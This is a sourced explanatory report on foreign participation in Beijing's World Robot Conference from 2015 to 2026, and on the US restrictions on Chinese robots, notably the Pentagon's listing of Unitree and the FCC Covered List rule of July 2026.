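# Beijing's World Robot Conference: foreign participants, Western readings and the dispute over Chinese robots

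## Foreign companies and speakers at the conference, 2015 to 2025

The World Robot Conference (WRC) is an annual robotics event in Beijing that Chinese state bodies set up in November 2015. It consists of a forum of talks and panels, a trade exhibition (the World Robot Expo) and a competition (the World Robot Contest), which began as a contest for teenagers. The hosts of the first editions were Beijing's municipal government, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the official umbrella body for the country's scientific societies. According to the conference's own brochure, the State Council, China's cabinet, approved the event. The Chinese Institute of Electronics, a learned society also called the China Electronics Society in English, housed the secretariat.

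On paper, the government has since stepped back from hosting. *Capital maps humanoid future at 2025 World Robot Conference* (Hao, 2025) named only two hosts for that year, the institute and the World Robot Cooperation Organization. But a Politburo member, the industry minister and the mayor of Beijing attended the opening ceremony, according to Beijing Daily's *World Robot Conference 2025 Opens in Beijing* (2025).

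Humanoid robots, which now draw much of the attention, are shaped roughly like people, usually with two arms and either two legs or a wheeled base. Quadrupeds are four-legged robots, which the press tends to call robot dogs. Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts through a physical body, such as a robot.

Officials were open about their aims for the conference. Li Yuanchao, then China's vice-president, told the 2015 audience that China was the world's biggest robot market but was "lagging behind in advanced robotic development". He asked companies from Europe, the United States and Japan to share technology with Chinese firms and offered market access in return, according to China Daily's *China looks overseas in robotics push* (2015). Luo Jun, who ran a Beijing robotics alliance, put Chinese makers' share of the home market at 20% and doubted that they could replace imports without foreign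 help. The stated aim had changed ten years later, when Mayor Yin Yong said he wanted Beijing to become a globally influential robotics hub and named the WRC among the events whose "brand influence" the city meant to build.

The conference is also meant to produce deals. The organisers claim 27.6 billion yuan of trade over the first four editions, but their brochure describes the 2015 figure once as the value of cooperation agreements and once as trade volume, so actual sales may have been much lower.

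### The early editions, 2015 to 2023

Many of the foreign companies at the first shows sold robots. China Daily reported that in 2015 China relied on ABB of Switzerland and KUKA of Germany for high-end robots in car making, electronics and logistics. *Liangjiang robotics enterprises feature at WRC* (Ge, 2015) describes that year's exhibit by Kawasaki of Japan, a section of a car factory with four spot-welding robots and one car body. Kawasaki came as one of seven firms from Liangjiang, a development zone in Chongqing where it already had a robot plant.

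The same suppliers also had speakers at the forum. The World Robot Conference's *会刊* (2015), the printed programme, lists ABB's Daniel Wäppling on the past and future of industrial robots, and Rodney Brooks, head of the American firm Rethink Robotics, on making robots easier to use. The Shanghai arms of ABB and of Japan's Fanuc had places on a panel about testing and certification. Bernd Liepert appeared as president of euRobotics, the European industry association, but was also KUKA's chief innovation officer. The association's vice-president, Rainer Bischoff, led research at KUKA. The industry bodies' aims are therefore hard to separate from those of their larger members.

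Twelve foreign or international organisations supported that first conference, including the International Federation of Robotics, the robotics society of the engineering body IEEE, and national associations from the United States, Japan, South Korea, Italy, Israel and Germany. The programme set aside time for the Chinese Institute of Electronics to sign a cooperation memorandum with international bodies. Some associations had a more direct commercial interest. In 2017 Vitaly Nedelskiy, president of the Russian Association of Robotics, brought seven Russian companies and told China Daily (2017) that Russian robotics firms preferred Chinese partners.

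The scientists mostly gave research talks. Oussama Khatib of Stanford spoke about a diving robot, Paolo Dario of Pisa about swallowable cameras, and Homayoon Kazerooni of Berkeley about exoskeletons. A few also had jobs in China. Toshio Fukuda, a Japanese pioneer of very small robots, chaired sessions in 2015 and 2016 and held a post at the Beijing Institute of Technology under a state scheme for recruiting foreign experts. Rolf Pfeifer, formerly of Zurich, taught at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

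Frank Tobe, publisher of the trade site The Robot Report, wrote the fullest Western account of an early edition, Robohub's *Beijing World Robot Conference drew big crowds and notable speakers* (2016). He counted more than 145 vendors in a hall with separate areas for international and domestic industrial robots. Siasun, a Chinese maker, had the largest stand. China Daily's *Main Forum Schedule* (2016) lists more than thirty people from universities, companies and associations outside China, including Liepert for KUKA, the head of the German automation firm Festo in Greater China, a sales executive from the educational robot maker Intelitek, Grady Booch of IBM on the future of AI, and Robin Ren of Tesla on connected cars.

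Chinese officials treated some of these guests as rivals as well as teachers. In the Jamaica Observer's *Chinese robots wow at conference in Beijing* (2016), Niu Nutao, a national lawmaker, complained that China lacked companies able to compete with ABB and Kuka. China was also weak in components. China Services Info's *Robot makers eye innovation to tackle challenges* (2018) reports that ABB and Japan's Yaskawa had traditionally dominated controllers, servo motors and speed reducers, the parts that steer and drive a robot arm. Component suppliers also took part in the forum. The World Robot Conference's *Attendees* page, which does not sort names by year, includes managers from SMC, a Japanese maker of pneumatic parts, and Kollmorgen, an American maker of motors and drives.

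After 2018 the evidence becomes patchy. An IEEE speaker list for 2019 includes the heads of the American, Israeli and Russian associations and a McKinsey partner. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *World Robot Conference (WRC)* page confirms five consecutive editions up to that year. Chinese media called the 2025 event the tenth, which implies one missed year in between. By 2023 the show was again drawing over 140 companies, and Festo was flying its mechanical birds there, according to China Daily's *World Robot Conference 2023 sees record number of new products* (2023).

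### Tesla's Optimus at the 2024 show

Tesla took its humanoid, Optimus, to the August 2024 edition, where it stood motionless in a clear box next to the company's cars, according to CNBC's *Tesla's Optimus faces stiff humanoid competition at Beijing robot conference* (2024). In *China's robot makers chase Tesla to deliver humanoid workers*, Li and Krolicki (2024) described for Reuters a plexiglass box beside a Cybertruck, with a sign promising more than 1,000 of the robot's "compatriots" in the factory the following year. Visitors still crowded round to take photographs.

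The organisers of the 2024 conference counted 27 humanoids among the exhibits of 169 companies (Beijing Municipal Government, *27 Humanoid Robots Made Their Debut Appearance at 2024 World Robot Conference*, 2024). In *China's own Tesla Optimus?*, a South China Morning Post report, Jiang (2024) called Tesla's Optimus the only foreign competitor present. Chinese robots nearby waved, walked, played the zither and fetched cans of soda.

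Gizmodo made a joke of the contrast in *Elon Musk's Optimus Robot Debuts at World Robot Conference*, with a headline adding that the robot "Doesn't Do Any Robot Things". Li and Krolicki used the show to argue that China was applying the formula behind its electric cars: state support, many new entrants, fierce price competition and a deep supply chain. Chinese rivals and analysts told them that Tesla had an early lead in AI, but that China could lower production costs.

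CNBC was the most careful of the three. Its reporter noted that some of the Chinese robots moved stiffly and slowly, and that visitors could not always tell whether a machine was acting on its own or under remote control. Wei Cao, a partner at the investment firm Lanchi Ventures, guessed that Tesla saw no need to send an engineer to run demonstrations when its videos already showed what Optimus could do. Tesla did not reply to CNBC, so its reason is unconfirmed. Cao put American robot technology one to two years ahead of China's, and said China could supply more than 95% of a humanoid's parts itself. His estimate of the American lead deserves some weight because Lanchi had invested in Agibot, one of the Chinese humanoid makers at the show, which gave him a reason to favor the Chinese side. Nobody switched on Tesla's robot, so the display gave no evidence of what it could do, only of how much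 effort Tesla was willing to put into a Beijing trade fair.

Other foreign participation was modest that year. Jeff Burnstein, president of the Association for Advancing Automation, the main American robotics trade body, spoke by recorded video and showed footage of humanoids from firms such as Agility. Shigeki Sugano, president of the Robotics Society of Japan, told the forum that a single robot might do simple housework and nursing by about 2030, partly with human help. He did not expect fully autonomous humanoids until after 2050.

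### The Commission's reading in October 2024

On 10 October 2024 the staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to report on how trade with China affects national security, published a paper, USCC's *Humanoid Robots* (2024). They wrote that American and Chinese firms led the field, but that no general-purpose, autonomous humanoid was yet viable for any use. Chinese machines seemed competitive in weight, height and speed. Citing a Chinese analyst, the staff judged that Chinese robotics firms lagged in the precision, durability and reliability of their hardware. They also judged China to be behind the United States, Japan and Germany in sensors important for movement.

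They reported that many Chinese start-ups had built their robots on chips and software from the American company Nvidia, a dependence that was not visible on the exhibition floor. Huawei and the robot maker Leju were already assembling a domestic alternative. Overall, they judged that Chinese firms were "rapidly catching up".

The staff also corrected a claim, repeated in Li and Krolicki's story and other Western coverage, that Beijing had called for "mass production" of humanoids by 2025. They argued that the ministry's Chinese phrase made better sense in context as production in batches, meaning the ability to build more than one-off prototypes. That is a much smaller ambition, so readers who accepted the stronger translation would have overestimated both the plan and any later shortfall.

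The paper has limits as independent evidence. The commissioners did not endorse it, and the staff worked largely from press reports and companies' own videos. Its notes cite Li and Krolicki's dispatch from the WRC, so the two readings overlap. Parts of it also dated quickly. It cited Chinese industry representatives as saying that humanoid firms were "not generating commercial sales yet". The following July, Agibot and Unitree won orders worth 124 million yuan from the state telecoms company China Mobile, as City News Service's *Robots enter a new era of commercialization* (2025) reported. Unitree, a Hangzhou maker of quadrupeds and humanoids, has since become the main target of American security complaints.

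### Nvidia and the buyers in 2025

The 2025 edition ran from 8 to 12 August. CGTN's *World Robot Conference Opens in Beijing with 100-plus Cutting-edge Robotics Products* (2025) reported about 200 companies, 1,500 exhibits and 50 makers of full-body humanoids at the opening. Nvidia was the most prominent foreign company. Rev Lebaredian, its vice-president for simulation technology, said in a speech that China could drive the next technological revolution in robotics because it had the largest pool of top graduates in computer science and AI, and a manufacturing base that could build robots cheaply, put them to work and improve them with the data they collected. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2025) carried the speech under a headline about optimistic foreign experts. Xinhua is China's state news agency and Nvidia had Chinese customers, so both had reason to be favourable.

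Pandaily's *NVIDIA Partners with Unitree; GALBOT Launches Humanoid Robot Smart Retail Solution* (2025) described the Nvidia products those customers used. Unitree tuned the movements of its new R1 humanoid in Isaac Sim, a program in which a virtual copy of a robot can practise without risk to the real one. Galbot, a Beijing exhibitor, put Nvidia's Jetson Thor computer inside a humanoid that stacked and unstacked pallets. The founders of both companies appeared alongside Lebaredian at the show. The Shanghai firm Fourier had also trained its GR-3 humanoid with Nvidia's tools.

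Evidence of foreign buyers is weaker. The newsletter China Innovation Watch reported in *Chinese humanoids gain edge in retail, logistics* (2025) that Japanese and Korean executives were scouting for Chinese robot suppliers, but it gave this a single line without names, numbers or orders. The Beijing Municipal Government's *World Robot Conference 2025 Concluded with Impressive Results* (2025) reports that Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, published 29 procurement and cooperation requests, and that robotics associations from Nepal and Cameroon described what they wanted robots for. It is unknown how many of these requests led to purchases.

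Juha Roening, vice-president of the European industry body euRobotics, called for Europe and China to cooperate in the robotics supply chain. Massimiliano Zecca of Loughborough University proposed that Britain and China work together on open standards and shared datasets, with care of the elderly as a testing ground. China's vice-president had asked Europeans for their technology in 2015, but euRobotics was now seeking a place in a supply chain where China was strong.

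### Did the foreign role change?

By 2025, foreign companies came to the conference to supply chips and software for humanoids rather than to sell humanoids to China. Nvidia's products were inside the exhibits, and the only foreign humanoid of note in 2024 had stood still in its box. In industrial robots, foreign companies had not switched from selling to China to supplying chips and software and buying Chinese machines. ABB and Festo were both still exhibiting in 2025, according to CAST's *10th World Robot Conference kicks off in Beijing* (2025), a reprint from the Global Times. Li and Krolicki had found a year earlier that Fanuc, ABB and Kuka still led the market in factory arms, although the Chinese appliance maker Midea by then owned Kuka. Foreign computing firms were not new to the conference, since Intel and IBM had sent speakers to the first two editions.

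The organisers' figures cannot settle the matter.

| Year | Exhibitors | Foreign participation on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 209, including institutes and universities | 12 supporting bodies | World Robot Conference |
| 2016 | 130 companies | 13 supporting bodies; over 400 foreign contestants | World Robot Conference |
| 2017 | 140 companies | 15 supporting bodies | World Robot Conference |
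| 2018 | 166 companies from 16 countries | 21 supporting bodies | World Robot Conference |
| 2023 | over 140 companies | no separate figure | China Daily |
| 2024 | 169 companies | about 10 overseas scholars and experts | Beijing Municipal Government; CAST |
| 2025 | 220 companies | 28 supporting bodies; 1,731 foreign visitors; 160 foreign contestants | Beijing Municipal Government |

None of these totals separates overseas exhibitors from Chinese ones, and even for 2018 there is no count of how many of the 166 companies came from the other fifteen countries. A yearly count of foreign exhibitors would have to start from the exhibitor directories, such as the one in the 2015 programme. The numbers are also inconsistent. Tobe's vendor count for 2016 was higher than the organisers' own, and the organisers' brochure lists 116 experts at the 2015 forums in one place and more than 200 in another.

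Burnstein, who attended in 2025, told Hao that international participation had grown significantly and that the conference was now a truly global event. The Global Times figures support the claim of growth, with overseas scholars and experts rising from around 10 to over 80 in a year. But the 2016 schedule had more than thirty foreign names on the main stage, so at least some of that rise looks like a recovery from a very low point. The foreign share of contestants seems to have fallen from roughly one in six in 2016 to fewer than one in sixty in 2025, because the field grew past 10,000 while the number of foreigners shrank. The contest changed a lot in between, and the organisers may not have counted the same way both times.

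The supplier relationship continued after the period these records cover. In 2026 NVIDIA announced a reference humanoid for academic research, which combines its computing platform with a robot that researchers will buy from Unitree.

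## The United States restricts Chinese robots, May 2025 to July 2026

Unitree makes more humanoids than almost any other company. The research firm Omdia estimates that manufacturers shipped about 15,000 worldwide in 2025, and that Unitree and its Chinese rival Agibot each shipped more than 5,000 (Chan, 2026, *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, Associated Press). American makers such as Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most.

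Unitree's main products in the United States are the G1, H2 and R1 humanoids and the Go2, B2 and A2 quadrupeds, according to the prospectus for its Shanghai share sale (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). The prospectus also shows that foreign customers supplied more than 40% of the company's revenue. The American share fell to 13.3% in the latest reporting period, from 19.5% in the previous one.

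Many of the American buyers are researchers. In *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, Alden wrote that American laboratories and start-ups overwhelmingly use Unitree humanoids because no others on the market have an open development platform, which lets buyers program the robots themselves. Alden works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that wants Chinese robots kept out, so he had no reason to exaggerate Unitree's advantages.

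### The committee's letter of May 2025

On 6 May 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a bipartisan committee on competition with China's Communist Party, wrote to the defence secretary, the commerce secretary and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). It asked them to investigate Unitree and consider three designations. The Pentagon could name Unitree on its Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies. The Commerce Department could add it to the Entity List, which would require American firms to get a licence before exporting to it. The FCC could put its robots on the Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk.

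American critics of Chinese robots claim that Unitree serves the Chinese military, that its robots can be hacked or leak data, and that dependence on Chinese supply is dangerous regardless of the supplier. These claims need different evidence, and the committee concentrated on the first two.

The committee's evidence of military ties is uneven. It wrote that Unitree had sold robots to Beihang University and North University of China, both known for weapons research, and cited procurement notices, but the title of the Beihang notice describes a purchase of force-feedback gloves. The committee also noted, citing the Guardian, that a Unitree quadruped carrying a rifle appeared in a joint exercise by Chinese and Cambodian troops in 2024. The army evidently had a Unitree robot and armed it, but that does not establish who sold it or for what purpose. The committee relied on a pseudonymous article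 on a Chinese news platform for its claim about the B2's battlefield upgrades.

The committee's most serious allegation is that Unitree signed a partnership in 2025 with a military supplier, Chongqing Jianshe, one of the makers of the Chinese army's "Machine Wolf" robot. But the committee's sources were a WeChat post and an online item headlined as speculation about the cooperation.

State support is better documented. Unitree's chief executive, Wang Xingxing, had a prominent seat at Xi Jinping's meeting with technology executives in February 2025. Hangzhou named the company one of its "six little dragons", start-ups the city favours with funding. The committee reported that emergency public money once saved Unitree from collapse. Tianjin's police ordered quadrupeds in 2021. None of this is work for the army, although the committee treated China's industrial and military policies as closely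 connected.

The security claim is better supported, because outside researchers examined the machines. In March 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree had shipped robots with an undocumented remote-access service already switched on. The service connected the robots to servers in China, and anyone with the right key could watch their video or get into their systems. They found 1,900 connected robots. They accepted that such services have legitimate uses, but called this one a backdoor because Unitree had not told its customers about it. The title of their report refers to one older quadruped, the Go1, while the committee wrote about Unitree robots in general.

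The committee added that Unitree's privacy policy places user data in China, where companies must comply with state security demands. It gave no example of such a demand. It also noted that the US Army had obtained waivers for two Go1 robots in 2023 and a Go2 in 2024.

Beijing's replies have been general. After the Pentagon listed Unitree in June 2026, the foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching national security and "unjustifiably suppressing Chinese companies". It did not discuss the evidence on military ties, state funding or software flaws. Unitree had not responded publicly when The Next Web covered the listing in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* (2026).

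### From a tariff inquiry to the Pentagon's list

In the first federal step after the letter, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in September 2025 into imports of robots and industrial machinery in general. It acted under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, a 1962 law that allows the president to restrict imports if the department finds that they threaten national security. The investigation itself imposes no restrictions. The department had 270 days to report, and that period ended by June 2026. In late July, *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026) still described tariffs as under consideration.

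A House homeland security subcommittee named Unitree in the title of a hearing on 17 March 2026. In *Statement by Max Fenkell*, Fenkell (2026), head of policy at Scale AI, an American company that prepares training data, argued that China's real advantage was data. He put China's share of commercially available robot training data at roughly 90% and said it cost 60% less. Both figures are Scale AI's internal estimates, and the company would profit if American robot makers stopped buying from China.

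Fenkell's fellow witness Matthew Malchano, a vice-president at the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, said his company's quadruped, Spot, had dominated sales to universities from 2020 to 2022. In the previous 12 to 18 months, he said, cheaper Chinese brands, particularly Unitree, had taken over that market, and police departments were starting to buy them too. He argued that buyers can almost never rule out tampering by the manufacturer. He wanted a broader strategy as well as measures against named firms, because Unitree was only one of dozens of Chinese companies with state support. Malchano's company competes with Unitree, but his account of the universities agrees with Alden's.

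Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected little to come of it soon because the administration was stretched and the midterm elections were coming, he told the South China Morning Post in a story The Star reprinted as *US sounds alarm over China's humanoid robots amid security concerns*. The administration, however, acted twice in the next five months.

Congress moved more slowly. On 26 March the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer introduced the *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. According to Cotton's office, it would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots, including humanoids, made by "foreign entities of concern". It would not restrict private buyers. The bill's last known step is its referral to the Senate's homeland security committee.

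The Pentagon listed Unitree under Section 1260H on 8 June 2026. It had published a similar list in February and withdrawn it without explanation. The new list named 188 companies, including Alibaba and Baidu. The Next Web noted that the Pentagon need not publish evidence for a listing and that the criteria are broad enough to cover consumer technology companies. The listing therefore adds little evidence about Unitree and the army beyond what the committee had already offered.

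A 1260H listing legally restricts the Pentagon's purchasing. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026) explains that a listing does not freeze a company's assets or stop American exports to it. But from 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their products indirectly through contractors. Many businesses also avoid listed companies out of caution, so a listing can do more commercial damage than the legal restrictions alone would.

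China retaliated on 22 June. Its commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to ten American entities, including the marine robot maker Jaia Robotics, the drone maker Red Cat and the rare-earth producer MP Materials. The finance ministry barred government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies, but exempted goods that American-owned firms make in China. Geopolitechs judged the response largely symbolic, because most of the targets were defence contractors that sold little or nothing to China.

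The committee's request for an Entity List designation seems to have gone unanswered. Neither the coverage of the June listing nor the reported warnings in Unitree's July prospectus mentions such a designation. It would probably have hurt Unitree more than the Pentagon's list, since Chinese humanoid makers depend on American chips and software.

On 22 July the House passed its annual defence bill, which included the GUARD Act as section 163. According to Cleary Trade Watch (2026), a law firm's trade blog, the section would bar the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries such as China, but would exempt assistive medical devices and robots permanently installed in factories. Existing purchasing rules may already rule out most of these sales. The section will take effect only if the final defence act includes it.

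### The FCC decision of 28 July

The measure with the widest reach came six days later, on 28 July, when the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the Covered List. The FCC cannot add equipment on its own initiative, so it acted on a determination sent the day before by a group of security agencies that the White House had convened.

Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the Covered List cannot get it. The rule therefore applies to manufacturers and sellers of new models. The FCC (2026) stated in its fact sheet that the rule does not affect sales to the federal government. By contrast, the restrictions in the Pentagon listing and the two proposals in Congress apply only to government purchases.

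Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the definition. An advanced robotic device is a mobile machine that meets all of these conditions:

- It can move or navigate on the ground.
- It works at a distance from a human operator, on commands, sensor data or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), counting any docking or ground station.
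- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software, on board or remote, that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation.

The definition covers far more than humanoids and quadrupeds. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that robot vacuums and lawn mowers count if they meet its conditions. It excludes connected road vehicles, rail vehicles, drones, unmanned underwater vehicles, regulated medical devices, and fixed robots for industrial or medical use.

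The next step is to decide whether the robot is "foreign-produced". The agencies borrowed the test for this from the Buy American rules for government purchasing. A robot avoids the label only if it is manufactured in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Neither the owner's nationality nor the place of design matters. The law firm Sidley points out in *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) that parts from allied countries count as foreign.

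Models that the FCC authorized before 28 July can stay on sale. Until at least 1 January 2029, a waiver also lets their makers issue software updates that protect users or keep the robots working, but it does not cover hardware changes. Robots that had no authorization on 28 July get no such protection, even if they were already in a warehouse.

The maker of a foreign-produced robot can still apply for conditional approval from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). Applications close on 1 January 2028, and the department's decision is final. The company must disclose its owners, directors, parts and suppliers, any foreign government influence and the origin of its software, and must present a plan with dates for manufacturing in the United States.

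Five cases show how the rule works.

| Robot | Can its maker sell it in the United States? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1, already authorized | Yes | The rule applies to new models |
| New Unitree model built in China | Only with conditional approval | Foreign-produced |
| New humanoid built in Japan | Only with conditional approval | Foreign-produced; the alliance makes no difference |
| Fixed factory arm, from any country | Yes, as far as this rule goes | Outside the definition |
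| US-assembled humanoid with $5,000 of domestic parts out of $10,000 | Probably only with conditional approval | 50% is below the 65% threshold |

In practice the Japanese company has much better prospects than Unitree, which would need clearance from the department that had listed it as a Chinese military company seven weeks earlier. The first approvals, on 9 September, went to four lawn mowers from Husqvarna of Sweden, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026). The factory arm would need reassessing if its maker put it on a mobile base.

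The American company in the last row would need more than $6,500 of domestic parts, or more than $7,500 from 2029. It might be exempt. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) notes that the Buy American rules generally waive the parts test for commercial off-the-shelf goods. Alden replies that the waiver applies to government acquisitions, whereas the Covered List governs import and sale, and he wants the FCC to rule out the exemption. Until it does, an American start-up with a standard product cannot be sure whether its robot counts as foreign.

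### The arguments over the ban

The agencies gave two reasons for the decision. Attackers could take control of networked robots or use them to watch Americans, and reliance on foreign production left American supply chains open to disruption. The agencies did not conclude that any particular manufacturer served an army. Sidley reports that the agencies' evidence included a 2026 flaw that exposed camera feeds and interior maps from thousands of household robots.

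The risk of hacking only partly explains the rule. Existing models can stay on sale whatever their flaws, while a more secure successor built abroad needs special permission. Robots made in the United States can also have insecure software. Concern about dependence on foreign supply better explains the parts test, the inclusion of allies and the demand for American factories.

Supporters often spoke openly about the industrial aim. The FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026) collects endorsements of the decision. In it, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee behind the 2025 letter, said the decision both protected the country and strengthened its robotics industry. Evan Beard, head of the American manufacturer Standard Bots, said subsidised foreign robots would not be allowed to dominate the market as foreign products had in solar power. Standard Bots, which had lobbied for such a measure,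 and Boston Dynamics, which also welcomed it, both stand to gain from less competition.

Alden, who made the fullest case for restrictions, argued that keeping a robot's data in the United States would not be enough, because an attacker might still disable or take control of the machine. He said that acting now would cost far less than replacing millions of robots later. He also thought that no American company could rationally invest in a cheap, open humanoid while it had to compete with subsidised Chinese ones. A protected market, he argued, would create the demand for an "American Unitree".

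China's foreign ministry called the decision protectionism that would hurt American companies and consumers. The commerce ministry said the rule only appeared non-discriminatory, and it threatened countermeasures. The complaint about discrimination has some merit. According to Ma, four sources told Reuters they expected many non-Chinese suppliers to get exemptions, as they had under the earlier restrictions on drones and routers. China will itself require export licences for certain legged robots from 29 December, according to TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026).

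American researchers and investors objected that the ban would cut laboratories off from the robots they use. Alden answered that a company or institution can still import up to 4,000 units of each new model for testing and development. That meets most of the objection for now, but the FCC has proposed lowering the limit to 40, which Alden supports. Forty would be plenty for most university groups, though perhaps too few for a start-up that wants to train its software on a large fleet.

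Several analysts doubted that the ban would do China much harm. Kangyuxiao Li of Morningstar told Chan that it removed an important future market but would not materially slow Chinese development, because China had a large manufacturing base and other export markets. Rueben Scriven of Interact Analysis told Demaitre that most Chinese humanoid makers had not yet entered the United States and were looking to the Asia-Pacific region first. He thought the American industry was more likely to suffer, since cheap Chinese machines had been introducing customers to humanoids. The short-run harm to Unitree also looks limited, since by its own figures the United States supplies less than a seventh of its revenue, and its current models are still on sale there. In its prospectus, the company named two larger risks, that new models would not be approved and that the FCC would later withdraw authorization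 from the old ones.

Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, questioned whether the ban would create an American industry. He pointed to drones, where years of restrictions on the Chinese maker DJI had not produced a competitive American manufacturer for the mass consumer market. Robot makers would still need actuators, batteries and magnets, and China does more than 90% of the world's refining of rare earths for magnets. A company can therefore assemble its robots in the United States and still depend on China. The 65% test is meant to address this dependence, but the same dependence makes the test hard to pass.

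Nvidia's work with Unitree is awkward for Washington. The company presented its Unitree-based reference humanoid in June 2026, the month of the Pentagon listing. The listing did not forbid this, because it restricts the Pentagon's purchases. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at Omdia, told Chan that the FCC decision could interfere with such collaborations. Researchers can keep buying a body that the FCC has already authorized, but Unitree would need the Pentagon's approval to sell a redesigned one commercially in the United States.

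## The August 2026 conference and how it was read abroad

The 2026 conference opened in Beijing on 19 August, three weeks after the FCC decision, and lasted five days. China IP News' *2026 WRC Robot Mode* (2026) reports the organisers' figures of 373 exhibitors, more than 3,000 products and 557,000 visits. The 2025 edition had 220 exhibitors and 271,000 visits. Many foreign reports used the organisers' July forecasts of "more than 300" companies and 2,000 exhibits.

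### Who came from abroad

The 2026 figures separate foreign exhibitors from Chinese ones, unlike the totals for earlier years. The organisers invited 40 overseas companies to exhibit, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026). That is about one exhibitor in nine. But Castillo's *From robot dogs to helpers, China puts robotics ambitions on display* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report from the opening day, said there was "no sign of other countries exhibiting".

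The AP report is wrong if taken literally, because RealSense, an American maker of vision systems for robots, had a stand and gave a product talk there that afternoon. The organisers' notice, World Robot Conference's *RealSense新品介绍路演活动* (2026), lists the exhibitor as the company's Beijing subsidiary, under a Chinese name, so a reporter could easily have taken it for a Chinese firm. RealSense's chief marketing officer, Mike Nielsen, told Xinhua that China was a highly strategic market and was becoming the centre of humanoid technology.

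The official summaries do not name the other overseas companies, and RealSense may not be among the 40, since it took part through a Beijing company. The Chinese word for "overseas" in these figures normally includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. Some foreign involvement was not visible on the exhibition floor. For example, Lumos Robotics, a Chinese exhibitor, has funding from Japan's Mitsubishi Electric.

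Some evidence supports the organisers' claim that foreign participation grew. Alexander Verl, a Stuttgart professor who chairs the research committee of the International Federation of Robotics, was attending his fifth WRC. He told People's Daily's overseas edition (2026) that the number of overseas exhibitors had risen sharply. His federation supports the conference, so he is not neutral, but he could compare it with earlier editions. A report by the German broadcaster DW, *Chinese robot makers turn humanoid hype into useful work* (Tilton, 2026), described the exhibitors as "mostly domestic", which is consistent with both his account and the figure of 40.

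A second conflict is over whether 26 is the number of countries represented by the exhibitors or by the competition's contestants. Xinhua's *Inside 2026 World Robot Conference* (2026) claimed more than 300 exhibitors "from 26 countries", and a Xinhua photo caption, *Robots show off skills at 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing* (2026), repeated this. Beijing's government said instead that the competition had 17,802 contestants from 26 countries. The government is probably right, because it gave the number alongside exact counts of teams and contestants, while neither Xinhua item names a single exhibitor's country. Forty overseas companies could come from 25 countries besides China, but it would then be a coincidence that the exhibitors and the contestants both came from 26 countries.

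In July Zhao Yunfeng, secretary-general of the Chinese Institute of Electronics, said international guests made up 30% of speakers at the main forum, according to Global Times' *WRC 2026 to open in Beijing with record global participation* (2026). By the closing day, China Economic Net's *2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing E-Town Draws Record Foreign Visitors* (2026) was giving the figure as 30% of the main forum's "participants". Zhao's version is preferable, although it describes the programme six weeks before the event. The organisers also counted 30 supporting international organisations, two more than in 2025, including the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and the robotics society of the IEEE.

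Foreign visitors increased most of all, from 1,731 to over 10,000. If each came once, they still accounted for only about 2% of the 557,000 visits. A Spanish visitor told China Economic Net that China's wider visa-free entry had helped. *黄仁勋女儿也来看，世界机器人大会不可错过的7大趋势* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, also reported more foreigners, including company staff and student groups. The headline refers to Madison Huang, an Nvidia marketing director and the chief executive's daughter, whom several visitors met in the halls.

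It is hard to tell how many of these people were buying. The business news outlet Yicai (2026) relayed a state television report that foreign buyers had flocked to the show, with admiring remarks from a Belgian and a Mexican. But some exhibitors told Zhidongxi that customers were probably a limited share of the crowd, and that many visitors were sightseers or people from other robotics firms. The organisers held their first "Procurement Day" that week, but their closing figures include no total for foreign orders.

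### What the foreign guests said

Jeff Burnstein of the Association for Advancing Automation (A3) gave the fullest account of the US–China race in an interview with the state-run Global Times and other outlets, reported in *China leading in global robotics race, but opportunities for China-US cooperation exist* (Zhang, 2026). He said China was ahead because it had followed a national strategy for more than a decade, while the United States had never had one. He also credited China's manufacturing strength and ready supply of components.

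His most interesting argument was that China's lead in numbers could become a lead in ability. China is putting more humanoids to work than any other country, he said, and those robots collect data that their makers can use to build better models. But he thought the United States still had the advantage in AI and software, and he assumed that North America would catch up. He described the question of who would lead as "still wide open". He saw room for cooperation on safety standards, which both countries need before humanoids can work near people in factories and warehouses. He repeated the point about standards to Science and Technology Daily, another state newspaper, which published it in Li (2026), *Robotics Wows the World at WRC 2026*.

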